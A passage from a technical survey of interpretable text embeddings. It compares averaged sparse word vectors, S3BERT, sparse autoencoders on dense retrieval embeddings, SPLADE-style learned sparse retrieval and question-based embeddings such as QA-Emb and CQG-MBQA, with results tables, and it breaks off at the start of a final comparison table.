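Words on the same topic share more active dimensions than chance would predict. In the 500-dimensional codes that Faruqui and colleagues plotted for "dog", "horse" and "fish", 102 dimensions are active for all three words and about 214 for at least one, which implies an average of 139 to 177 active dimensions per word. With random overlap, three such words would activate about 310 to 365 dimensions between them, so the actual total is at least 30% lower. The reduction would probably be smaller for most sentences, because they mix words from several topics with words such as "the" and "because". Ten words that each activate 9% of the dimensions could together activate anything from 9%, if they all used the same ones, to 90%, if they shared none.

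A reader could examine only the largest values in the average, which tend to belong to dimensions that several words share. These dimensions give a fair idea of the topic, but the reader can miss a decisive word. For example, a dimension that is active only for "not" keeps a tenth of its value in a ten-word average, so that value may not be among the largest.

One way to avoid the problem is to learn sparse embeddings for the sentences themselves, as Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues do in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018).

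### What a conjunction adds

The clauses of a Tsetlin machine combine words without averaging. A clause such as "not AND good" is a non-linear feature that neither word has alone. If $x_{\text{good}}$ is 1 when "good" occurs in a text and 0 when it doesn't, and likewise for the other words, the score

$$x_{\text{good}} - x_{\text{bad}} - 2\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{good}} + 2\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{bad}}$$

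is 1 for "good" and "not bad", and −1 for "bad" and "not good". The products are the clauses "not AND good" and "not AND bad". Every term is readable, and a person can check the whole calculation by hand.

The Tsetlin machine autoencoder doesn't provide this ability for sentences, though, because it gives each word a fixed vector, and averaging these vectors leads to the same contradiction. In the classification tests, a BiLSTM combined the word vectors, so the results don't show that the clauses can represent phrases. Bhattarai and colleagues leave using clauses for sentence and document embeddings to future work.

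The clauses learned for words would work poorly as dimensions of a sentence embedding, with each dimension active when its clause is true of the sentence, because they are learned from sets of 25 merged texts. If "not" occurs in 10% of texts, it occurs in about 93% of such sets. "Not AND good" would then be true of almost every set that contains "good", so training would do little to keep "not" in the clause.

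The autoencoder also uses no negated words, so a clause cannot require a word to be absent, and a clause that is true of a text stays true when words are added. For example, the clause "good" is true of both "good" and "not good". The four-case score handles this by giving "not AND good" a negative weight that outweighs that of the clause "good". With negated words, a single clause could require "good" to be present and "not" to be absent, which is easier to read on its own.

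Neither kind of clause can recover word order from a set of words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so every clause gives the same result for both. Likewise, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" both satisfy "not AND good" and "not AND bad", because a clause records that "not" is in the text but not which word it applies to. Features for adjacent pairs of words, such as "dog bites", would separate these examples and remain readable. But a vocabulary of 40,000 words has 1.6 billion possible ordered pairs, and a pair such as "not good" would miss "not very good".

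### Training sparse vectors for averaging

Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015), in *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, keep averaging but train the word vectors to suit it. Their method extends Murphy and colleagues' non-negative sparse embedding by giving common phrases their own codes and adding a penalty to the objective:

$$\frac{\lambda_c}{2} \sum_{p=(i,j)} \left\| a_p - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_i + a_j) \right\|_2^2$$

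Here $a_p$ is the code of a phrase made up of words $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the phrase's code equals the average of its words' codes.

One of the strongest dimensions of "military aid" has top words such as "servicemen" and "commandos", and another has "guidance", "advice" and "assistance". The first is also strong for "military" and the second for "aid", so a reader can see what each word contributed to the phrase. A third strong dimension, with "compliments", "congratulations" and "replies", fits less well.

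Fyshe and colleagues used about 14,000 adjective-noun phrases and held back a third for testing. They predicted the word-use statistics of each test phrase from its two words and checked whether the correct phrase was the closest match among about 4,600. They also compared the similarities between phrases with human ratings and ran a word intrusion test, in which random guessing would find 16.7% of the intruders.

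| Vectors and way of combining them | Correct phrase ranked first | Correlation with human ratings | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors, weighted sum | 20% | 0.54 | 17.6% |
| Sparse vectors without the new penalty, weighted sum | 16% | 0.45 | 86.2% |
| Sparse vectors with the new penalty, average | 26% | 0.59 | 88.9% |

The ordinary sparse vectors were far more readable than the dense ones but worse for building phrases. The new penalty more than made up for this loss without reducing readability. When crowd workers judged which version's strongest dimension better matched a phrase, they chose the version with the penalty for 54.5% of phrases and the version without it for 29.5%. Many words occurred in both the training and the test phrases, so Fyshe and colleagues make no claim about how well the method works for unseen words.

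The readable dimensions also helped the researchers find errors. People rated "large number" and "great majority" as very similar (5.61 out of 7), but the phrases shared none of their ten strongest dimensions. The strongest dimension for "great majority" was about elections, with top words "candidacy", "candidate" and "caucus". The second strongest for "large number" was about names and addresses, which fits "number" in the sense of an identifying number. Averaging had carried the wrong senses of "majority" and "number" into the phrases.

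This method can't handle negation, because it represents a new phrase as the average of its words' codes. A phrase seen in training has its own code and can differ from the average, but the penalty discourages this. The experiments covered only adjective-noun phrases, where adding the two words' properties often makes sense.

### Dividing a sentence embedding into parts

In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) instead let a transformer combine the words, then train it to keep different aspects of meaning in different parts of the embedding. Their model, S3BERT, starts from SBERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. It assigns 16 of SBERT's 384 dimensions to each of 15 aspects, including negation, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and quantifiers such as "two". The remaining 144 dimensions, called the residual, hold everything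 else.

To train the parts, Opitz and Frank converted 1.5 million pairs of sentences into graphs that represent their meaning explicitly. For each aspect, a separate measure compares the two graphs. Training adjusts the transformer so that the cosine similarity between two negation parts, for example, predicts how closely the graphs match on negation. A second objective keeps the overall similarity of two sentences close to the score from the original SBERT. Producing the graphs took about three weeks, but the finished model runs without them.

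The table shows rank correlations with the graph measures, multiplied by 100, for six aspects.

| Aspect | Whole SBERT embedding | Matching part of S3BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 60.8 |
| Coreference | 23.2 | 43.3 |
| Quantifiers | 11.5 | 74.6 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 33.0 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | 51.1 |

The original SBERT's overall similarity score is almost useless for telling whether two sentences agree on negation. S3BERT's negation part does better, but its correlation of 33 is still weak. Dividing the embedding into parts did not reduce accuracy. On a standard test of sentence similarity, S3BERT's correlation with human ratings was 83.7, compared with 83.1 for SBERT. Without the second objective, S3BERT's correlation fell to 51.7.

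For "the man likes cheese" and "the man doesn't like cheese", the negation parts have a similarity of −0.30, while the concept parts are very similar. "The cat scratches a cat" and "the cat scratches itself" score about 0.8 overall but only 0.41 on coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing).

These values can be read as parts of the overall score. If $F_k$ and $F'_k$ are the parts for aspect $k$ in the embeddings $e$ and $e'$, and the residual counts as one more part, then

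$$\cos(e, e') = \sum_k \frac{|F_k|\,|F'_k|}{|e|\,|e'|}\,\cos(F_k, F'_k)$$

Each part's influence therefore depends on its length as well as its similarity. Opitz and Frank write that the negation part lowers the rating of the two cheese sentences, but S3BERT still gives them a moderately high score, as SBERT does. On the sentence-similarity test, the residuals' similarity alone had a rank correlation of 0.993 with the overall similarity. This suggests that the named parts have little effect on how S3BERT ranks sentence pairs, as expected, since training keeps the overall score close to SBERT's.

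Opitz and colleagues also point out in their later survey that the parts are interpretable only through their similarity values. The 16 numbers in a single sentence's negation part have no stated meaning, so a person can't tell from them whether the sentence is negated.

### How attention combines words

A transformer avoids the negation proof because it doesn't give words fixed vectors. Its central operation, attention, computes a new vector for each position in the text as a weighted average over all positions. Leaving out some details, the new vector at position $i$ is

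$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top M x_j)}{\sum_m \exp(x_i^\top M x_m)}$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector at position $j$, and $W$ and $M$ are matrices learned in training. This differs from ordinary averaging because the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the words themselves. "Not" can therefore have a different influence on "good" than on "bad". After each attention step, a small neural network transforms every vector non-linearly, which gives the model another way to reverse the effect of a word. The vectors also contain information about position, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can get different embeddings.

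The same properties make the result hard to trace. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, so it computes 14,400 weights for a text of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). These weights don't directly show how much each word mattered. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from other words, so a high weight on it may reflect any of them. Opitz and colleagues also warn that contextualisation may obscure what each input word contributed.

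Similarity scores are even harder to explain because they depend on how two texts interact. Opitz and colleagues describe a method that divides a score among pairs of words, one from each text. In the exact version, the contributions add up to the score, but the model needs extra training first. The method shows how much each pair contributed, but it doesn't make the model's intermediate steps readable.

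A model that can use word order does not necessarily use it correctly. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of sentiment analysis examples can be classified correctly from their most important word alone. A model can therefore do well in training while learning little about order. The paper tested BERT and a smaller version of it on sentences such as "The movie is good not gonna lie", where "not" should have no effect on "good". Both models failed on these sentences because they were not sensitive enough to whether "not" came before or after the adjective.

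## Sparse codes computed from transformer embeddings

Transformer embeddings reflect context and word order, but they are dense. Researchers have therefore returned to SPINE's method at a larger scale, training sparse autoencoders on transformer embeddings of whole texts. The transformer has already combined the words in a phrase like "not good", so the autoencoder only has to split the resulting vector into readable dimensions, called features.

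Most of this work concerns dense retrieval, a form of search in which a transformer embeds the query and the documents, and the system returns the documents most similar to the query. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained autoencoders on the 768-dimensional embeddings that SimLM, a retrieval model, produced for 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries from the MS MARCO collection.

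### More features than dimensions

The usual argument for the method is that networks represent features in superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and adding the directions together.

Suppose an embedding with two dimensions represents three features: "medicine" as (1, 0), "law" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "sport" as (−0.5, −0.87). A text about medicine and law is represented by their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Neither number identifies the text's topics by itself, because all three features affect the first dimension and two affect the second. But if only positive weights and at most two features are allowed, only "medicine" plus "law" gives (0.5, 0.87).

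A text about all three subjects would get (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. Recovery therefore depends on few features being active at once. *From superposition to sparse codes* draws on compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. Its theorems guarantee recovery under certain conditions. In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect checks such as readability tests.

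### Keeping the largest values

SPINE used two extra losses to make its codes sparse. Current autoencoders often use a top-k rule instead, like Makhzani and Frey's network. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, apply it to medical search. For a dense embedding $x$, they compute

$$u = W_e(x - b) + c, \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(u), \qquad \tilde{x} = W_d z + b$$

where $W_e$, $W_d$, $b$ and $c$ come from training. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in $u$, and any negative ones among them also become zero. In the three-feature example, an encoder could take the dot product of (0.5, 0.87) with each direction, which gives about 0.5 for "medicine", 0.5 for "law" and −1 for "sport". With $k = 2$, the code keeps the two correct features.

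A fixed $k$ gives a one-line query as many active features as a long passage. Park and colleagues use a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ texts, so some texts can have more active features than others. After training, a feature counts as active if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. Their codes have 24,576 features, of which 32 to 128 are active on average. At the lower setting, a passage has far fewer active dimensions than the roughly 270 that SPOWV used for a single GloVe word.

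### How much retrieval quality survives

Park and colleagues rebuilt SimLM's embeddings from the sparse codes and searched with the rebuilt vectors. They measured quality by MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage and counts 0 if the top ten contain none. To test readability, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated a feature most strongly and one random passage that didn't activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

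| Embedding | MRR@10 | Share of original MRR | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | 0.411 | 100% | 46% |
| 32 active features | 0.328 | 80% | 86% |
| 48 active features | 0.338 | 82% | 83% |
| 64 active features | 0.347 | 84% | 81% |
| 128 active features | 0.371 | 90% | 76% |

More active features improved retrieval but made each feature harder to read. The losses in retrieval quality were mostly in how the best results were ordered. Even with 32 active features, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 1,000 results fell only from 98.6% to 96.4%.

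Bouchacourt and Brison searched with the sparse codes themselves, comparing them by cosine similarity. The original vectors come from BGE, a general-purpose embedding model. They trained the autoencoder only on the CURE collection, both to reconstruct these vectors and to produce similar codes for a query and its relevant documents. The table shows NDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 100, with relevant documents counting more the higher they rank.

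| Collection | Original BGE | 64 active features | 256 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 53.06 | 57.07 | 60.50 |
| NFCorpus | 38.17 | 31.89 | 35.61 |
| MIRIAD | 77.24 | 68.75 | 73.85 |
| R2MED, bioinformatics | 27.04 | 22.50 | 28.10 |
| R2MED, biology | 12.72 | 8.30 | 10.06 |
| R2MED, medical sciences | 27.78 | 22.72 | 29.05 |

The gain on CURE comes from the training on relevant documents, not from sparsity. When Bouchacourt and Brison trained for reconstruction alone, codes with 64 active features scored 5.2 points below the original embeddings, and codes with 256 only matched them. On the five collections the autoencoder was not trained on, codes with 64 active features scored 65% to 89% as high as the original embeddings.

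*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also measures retrieval with rebuilt embeddings, but shows the results only in a chart without printed numbers. Its method is based on the idea that some of a document's meaning is too weakly represented in its embedding for an autoencoder to detect. A language model writes a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document. Three small networks then learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. The autoencoder trains on the embeddings of the documents, the queries and the generated texts, with up to 256 active features per embedding.

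Adding the three predicted embeddings to the search raised the average NDCG@10 over seven collections from 61.5 to 64.2 for e5-large, the main embedding model in the study. But all the vectors in this search were dense, so the gain doesn't show how much retrieval quality the sparse codes keep.

### Features as search terms

Because few features are active for each text, a search engine can treat them like words. The standard formula for keyword search, BM25, scores document $d$ for query $q$ as

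$$\sum_{t \in q} \log\frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5} \cdot \frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{t,d} + k_1 K_d}$$

where $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times term $t$ occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the term. $K_d$ grows with the document's length, and $k_1$ is a setting. Rare terms count for more, and each repetition of a term adds less than the one before.

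Park and colleagues replaced the word counts in a similar formula with feature activations. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 was 0.343 for the autoencoder with 32 active features and 0.368 for the one with 128, compared with 0.183 for BM25 on words. They tuned the formula on the same queries, so these scores are probably slightly too high. The features can match a query that uses "womb" with a passage that uses "uterus" instead. On 988 queries for which BM25's top 1,000 results did not include the relevant passage, the 128-feature version scored 0.143. SimLM scored 0.185 on these queries, although Park and colleagues call the two "on par".

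*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee et al., 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a model's token vectors before the model combines them into one embedding. Each token activates 16 of 32,768 features. The method adds up each feature's activations over the text, takes the square root of the sum and uses the result in place of a word count in BM25. The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct token vectors from general web text, without labels showing which documents are relevant to a query.

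The table shows the average NDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the 15 datasets of the BEIR benchmark.

| Model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without retrieval training | not reported | 0.245 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. Contriever gained the most and Nomic hardly changed. GTE-ModernColBERT, which normally compares texts token by token, kept 91% of its score. BERT's low score suggests that the useful features come from the transformer's retrieval training.

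The difference was much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector embeddings. Contriever's top 20 results included 2.7% of the relevant documents with its usual scoring and 51% with the features. Sparsity may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the usual scoring uses one vector for the whole text, while the features come from every token.

Adding up token codes also makes the result less sparse, as averaging sparse word vectors does. If the tokens activated features at random, a text of 100 tokens would have about 1,560 active features. The actual number is probably lower because related tokens share features, but a reader could still have a very long list to read.

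### Dimensions that start with names

Learned sparse retrieval avoids the need to label features by using the model's own vocabulary as its dimensions. The best-known method, SPLADE, builds on BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. BERT can therefore score each of about 30,500 words and pieces of words at every position in a text. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of vocabulary item $j$ at position $i$, its value in the SPLADE embedding is

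$$w_j = \max_i\, \log\big(1 + \max(0, s_{ij})\big)$$

A word can be active without occurring in the text, so a passage about the uterus could activate "womb". Training teaches the model to rank relevant documents highly and penalises it for activating too many words. SPLADE compares a query with a document by taking the dot product of their vectors, so a reader can see how much each word active in both added to the score.

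An early version of SPLADE scored 0.340 on MS MARCO in Park and colleagues' comparison, about the same as their 32-feature system. This version of SPLADE had about 92 active vocabulary items per passage, compared with 39 terms per passage in the BM25 index, so many of the items were probably terms that weren't in the passage. A later version, SPLADE-v3, averaged 0.502 on BEIR in tests by Clavié and colleagues.

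Neither group measured how often the active words fit the text. Retrieval scores don't measure this, because training rewards any set of active words that ranks the right documents highly, even if some of them make no sense to a reader. In Word Equations, the dimension named "shall" turned out to represent a formal tone, and a SPLADE dimension could also represent something other than the word it is named after.

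A successor called SPLARE replaces the model's vocabulary with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which don't come with ready-made names, and then trains for retrieval much as SPLADE does. Clavié and colleagues report moderate but consistent improvements over the same training with the model's own vocabulary. A vocabulary that readers can understand from the start therefore isn't necessarily the best one for search.

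### Writing and testing descriptions

Tens of thousands of features are too many for people to label by hand, so Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activated a feature most strongly, along with the activation values, and asked for a description of one to eight words. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, one of the descriptions was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

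Six graduate students then tried to pick out a passage from a set of ten, using the descriptions and strengths of its features. They were right 94.3% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough.

In a harder test, the students saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases. When SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, they were right 92% of the time. Judging by relevance alone would have given the wrong answer for these pairs, so the features must have helped. But the students could have matched entries in the feature lists without understanding the descriptions, and no comparison group saw only the texts.

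The lists also gave more weight to rare features. In the code for the passage about the 1960s, the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had an activation of 4.94, while the feature about 1960s benchmarks had 0.90. After weighting, the values were 0 and 5.80. A weight of zero means that the definitions feature is active for nearly every passage. Removing it makes the list more informative, but the list no longer shows which features are most active in the code.

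Bouchacourt and Brison tested feature descriptions on new texts. They gave MedGemma, a small medical language model, the five passages and five queries that activated a feature most strongly, plus two passages that didn't activate it. MedGemma wrote a topic, a short description and keywords for the feature. In a separate step, it received only this information and a text it hadn't used before, and estimated the probability that the feature was active for that text. The active examples were texts for which the feature was among the 20 strongest.

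The correlation (where 0 means no relationship) between these estimates and the correct answers was 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on the other five collections. A list of words typical of the same ten texts did almost exactly as well on CURE. The descriptions therefore carry some information, but the language model added little to ordinary word statistics.

Five medical experts did much better, and their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 feature-passage pairs. However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew these features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of about 2,400, so the result shows that experts can use the best descriptions but is weak evidence about typical ones.

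Cai and colleagues ran a similar test in which Qwen3-32B, another language model, judged whether texts matched a description. Its judgments tended to be more accurate for Xetrieval's features than for those of an ordinary autoencoder or an untrained one, but they again report the results only in a chart.

Clavié and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to sort their features by type, but they didn't test descriptions. About a third of the features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", whatever the context. A tenth represent a narrow idea, such as buying, and most of the rest represent broad topics, such as archaeology. The researchers checked 500 of Gemini's judgements and agreed with all of them. However, a feature's type doesn't tell a reader which texts activate it.

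### Explaining a search result

When a system compares sparse codes directly, a reader can calculate how much each feature added to the similarity. Bouchacourt and Brison give the example of a query about how kidney stones affect quality of life. Passage A, which answers the query, ranked first, while the irrelevant passage B ranked sixth. The activations in the table are scaled so that multiplying the query's value for a feature by the passage's value gives that feature's contribution to cosine similarity.

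| Feature | Query | Passage A | Contribution | Passage B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.340 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These four features account for about three quarters of each passage's similarity to the query. The last feature's label is doubtful because the query doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature may represent the impact of events or illnesses more generally.

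Another query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, and how often. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it had higher values for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", although its value for "infant health" was zero. A developer can see from this that the system gave too little weight to the patients' age.

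It is harder to explain the score of the original dense retriever in this way. If $z$ and $y$ are the codes of the query and the document, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the dot product of the two rebuilt embeddings contains

$$\sum_i \sum_j z_i\, y_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

With 32 active features on each side, this sum has 1,024 terms, and at most 32 of them pair a feature with itself. Each of the other terms is zero only if its two features have perpendicular directions, and 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions can't all be perpendicular to each other. A list of shared features therefore leaves out the part of the score that comes from pairs of different features, as well as whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

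Cai and colleagues tested whether the features shared by a query and a document mattered to the original similarity score. When they removed the directions of these features from the document's dense embedding, its similarity to the query fell on all seven collections. The average drop was larger with Xetrieval's features than with an ordinary autoencoder's. But to compare equal numbers of features, they used all the shared features from the ordinary autoencoder and only the strongest from Xetrieval, which could explain some of Xetrieval's advantage.

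But Xetrieval's descriptions are often more specific. For a query about Marx's account of profit, the ordinary autoencoder's shared features included "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval's included "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

### Whether the features are reliable

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, mostly of autoencoders trained on the internal vectors of language models. It distinguishes between recovering the right features, describing them correctly, showing that the model uses them and showing that they are useful for a task. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

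An autoencoder can fail to recover the true features even when they exist and are sparse. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features, in which a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. An autoencoder can also split one concept between several features, or a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the text lacks the concept. In the retinoid example, the "laboratory" feature was zero for the passage with the answer, although that passage lists blood tests and when to do them.

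Supporters can reply that retrieval scores are stable, but this doesn't show that the same features return in each run, because different sets of features could support equally good search. Clavié and colleagues trained each autoencoder five times and report the averages, and Bouchacourt and Brison report how much their scores varied between runs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, autoencoders trained on randomised and real language models had similar readability scores. A high score may therefore reflect patterns that were present before the model learned anything. One label may also fit several unrelated features.

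The retrieval studies partly address this. The odd-passage test gave 86% for Park and colleagues' features and 46% for SimLM's original dimensions, and Bouchacourt and Brison's features were more predictable than the original dimensions on every collection. Cai and colleagues compared their features with an untrained autoencoder. But none of these comparisons used a randomised transformer. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label's success on unseen texts as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they want tests with texts that are deliberately similar but should not activate the feature.

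How useful sparse codes seem depends on what they are compared with. Researchers can make a language model answer in a chosen language by adjusting its internal vectors directly or through an autoencoder's features. In one benchmark, the direct method scored 84.5 and the autoencoder 42.3, although the two used different layers of the model. Some of the reported advantages of sparse codes in classification also shrank when researchers used a better method to pool the dense vectors.

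Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an ordinary classifier on the dense vectors when the question is known in advance. They see more value in sparse autoencoders for discovering patterns or reusing the same features for many questions. Search fits the second case fairly well, because the designers of a retrieval system can't know what users will ask.

Even a reliable feature would leave much of a search result unexplained. A language model guessed the label "laboratory" from a handful of texts after training had fixed the feature, so the label is post hoc, like a label for a SPINE dimension. A reader could check one matrix multiplication and the top-k rule to find out why this feature was zero for a passage about blood tests. But the input to that multiplication is a dense vector of 1,024 numbers from BGE, and the autoencoder doesn't make it any easier to follow how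 the transformer calculated those numbers.

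## Text embeddings whose dimensions are questions or reference texts

Each dimension of a question-based embedding starts as a yes-or-no question in plain language, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder get their labels after training. The dimension's value for a text is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A model still has to answer the questions, and an embedding may need thousands of answers.

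In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced QA-Emb, an embedding whose dimensions are questions. They give a language model the text and a question such as "Does the input mention time?" and record its answer. Building the embedding means choosing good questions and doesn't require changing the language model's weights.

### Predicting brain activity with 29 questions

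Benara and colleagues designed QA-Emb for a problem in neuroscience. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in about 100,000 small regions of the brain. The task was to predict this activity from the words the person had just heard. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and two smaller language models answered them for each stretch of ten words. The predicted activity of a region is then a weighted sum of the answers:

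$$\hat{y} = \sum_j \theta_j\, a_j(x)$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the answer to question $j$ for the words $x$, and $\theta_j$ is a weight learned from the recordings.

On two stories held out for testing, QA-Emb's predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. This was 5% higher than with BERT's embeddings and 7% lower than with the best embeddings from the LLaMA language models. The main readable alternative was Eng1000, whose 985 dimensions record how often a word occurs near particular other words. The paper reports that QA-Emb's average correlation was 26% higher than Eng1000's, but one of its tables gives averages of 0.114 and 0.097, a difference of 18%.

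A standard statistical method for removing redundant inputs then cut the list to 29 questions, few enough to fit on one page. For one participant, these scored 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 for all of Eng1000. The short list makes QA-Emb look simpler than it is, because a language model with billions of weights has to process the ten words together to answer each question, while Eng1000 needs only a table of counts.

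The short list also made the weights informative. In the two participants whose brain activity was easiest to predict, the weights for a question about whether the sentence describes physical surroundings were high in areas that researchers already associated with places. An unlabeled dimension might have predicted the activity equally well, but neuroscientists couldn't have compared its weights with earlier findings.

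Users can also choose which dimensions to keep by reading their names. In another experiment, Benara and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the relevant questions from a list of 100 for each of four text collections. It kept about 26 on average, and the measure of how well the embeddings separated the classes of texts doubled from 0.095 to 0.191.

### How accurate the answers are

Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 datasets, each of which pairs a yes-or-no question with texts whose correct answers are known. The models were fairly accurate on average, but did little better than guessing on "Is the input about math research?" They wrongly answered yes for most of the texts that weren't about math research, which came from other quantitative fields such as chemistry. A model can therefore apply a question much more loosely than a reader would.

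The 54 questions were different from those used for the brain recordings, and the texts were longer, averaging over 50 words. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many answers in the brain-imaging study were right.

To save computation, Benara and colleagues also trained a smaller network to answer all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched the language model's 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Individual errors have little effect on the predictions because each prediction combines many answers. They matter more to a person reading the answers, since at this rate about three of 29 would differ from the language model's.

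### From clusters to questions

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that when a language model writes questions from a task description and a few examples, many of the questions are too general and get a yes for almost any text. They propose CQG-MBQA, a method that looks for questions that distinguish between similar texts.

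The method first converts a large collection of texts into dense embeddings and groups them into clusters. For each cluster, a language model receives some texts from the cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere. It must write questions whose answer is yes for the first group only. Sun and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing whales and dolphins. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. Asking whether the animal uses echolocation separates the cluster from both.

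Because the language model doesn't always follow these instructions, a filter tests each question on new texts from inside and outside the cluster:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{yes answers inside}}{\text{texts inside}} - \frac{\text{yes answers outside}}{\text{texts outside}}$$

If the answer to a question is yes for four of five texts inside the cluster and one of five texts outside it, the question's quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method keeps the best questions from each cluster and drops those that are too similar to another question. The final embedding has 9,614 questions.

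Putting thousands of questions about every text to a language model would be too expensive for a large collection. Sun and colleagues therefore use a language model to answer each question for about 1,000 texts, then train a small neural network to predict the answers. The network's input is the text's dense embedding $e$, and for question $j$ it computes

$$p_j = \sigma\big(C_j(e)\big), \qquad y_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_j > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

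where $C_j$ is the network for that question, $\sigma$ turns its output into a probability, and $\tau$ is the threshold for a yes. The encoder that produces $e$ stays fixed.

These predictions match the language model's answers 96% of the time. How good this is depends on how often the answer is yes. If only one answer in 20 were yes, always predicting no would match 95% of the time. The language model's answers can also be wrong, so a prediction that matches them isn't necessarily correct.

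### A three-question example

Sun and colleagues give a small example of an embedding with three questions, which ask whether a text is about AI, sports or food. For "Apple is a technology company", the answers are yes, no and no, so the embedding is [1, 0, 0]. The table adds two invented texts.

| Text | AI? | Sports? | Food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple is a technology company | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A robot learned to play tennis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
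| How to bake an apple pie | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two texts share one yes answer, and their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The first and third have a similarity of 0, although both contain the word "apple". A reader can see which answers produced each score.

A reader might also object to the first answer, because the sentence about Apple doesn't mention AI. The reader can notice this, which is an advantage over a dense embedding, but can't easily find out why the answer was yes. Suppose the predictor gives the sentence probabilities of 0.62 for AI, 0.04 for sports and 0.35 for food. A threshold of 0.5 produces [1, 0, 0]. A threshold of 0.3 produces [1, 0, 1], and the sentence now has a similarity of 0.71 to the apple pie recipe. The value of 0.35 might reflect the other meaning of "apple", but the reader can't confirm this from the predictor's output.

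Each probability comes from a dense vector whose dimensions are unlabelled. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of predictor and describes its structure. The predictor reduces the encoder's 1,024 numbers to eight and computes the probability from those, using about 8,200 learned weights per question. The questions in CQG-MBQA are readable, but the way it computes the answers is as opaque as the dense embedding it uses. The predictor also can't recover information the encoder has lost, so two texts with the same dense embedding get the same answer to every question.

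### Scores against dense and other readable embeddings

The table compares CQG-MBQA with dense embeddings and with other readable methods. Similarity is the rank correlation with human ratings on seven datasets, retrieval is NDCG@10 on six search collections, and clustering is the V-measure on seven datasets. All scores are averages, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Type | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
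|---|---|---|---|---|
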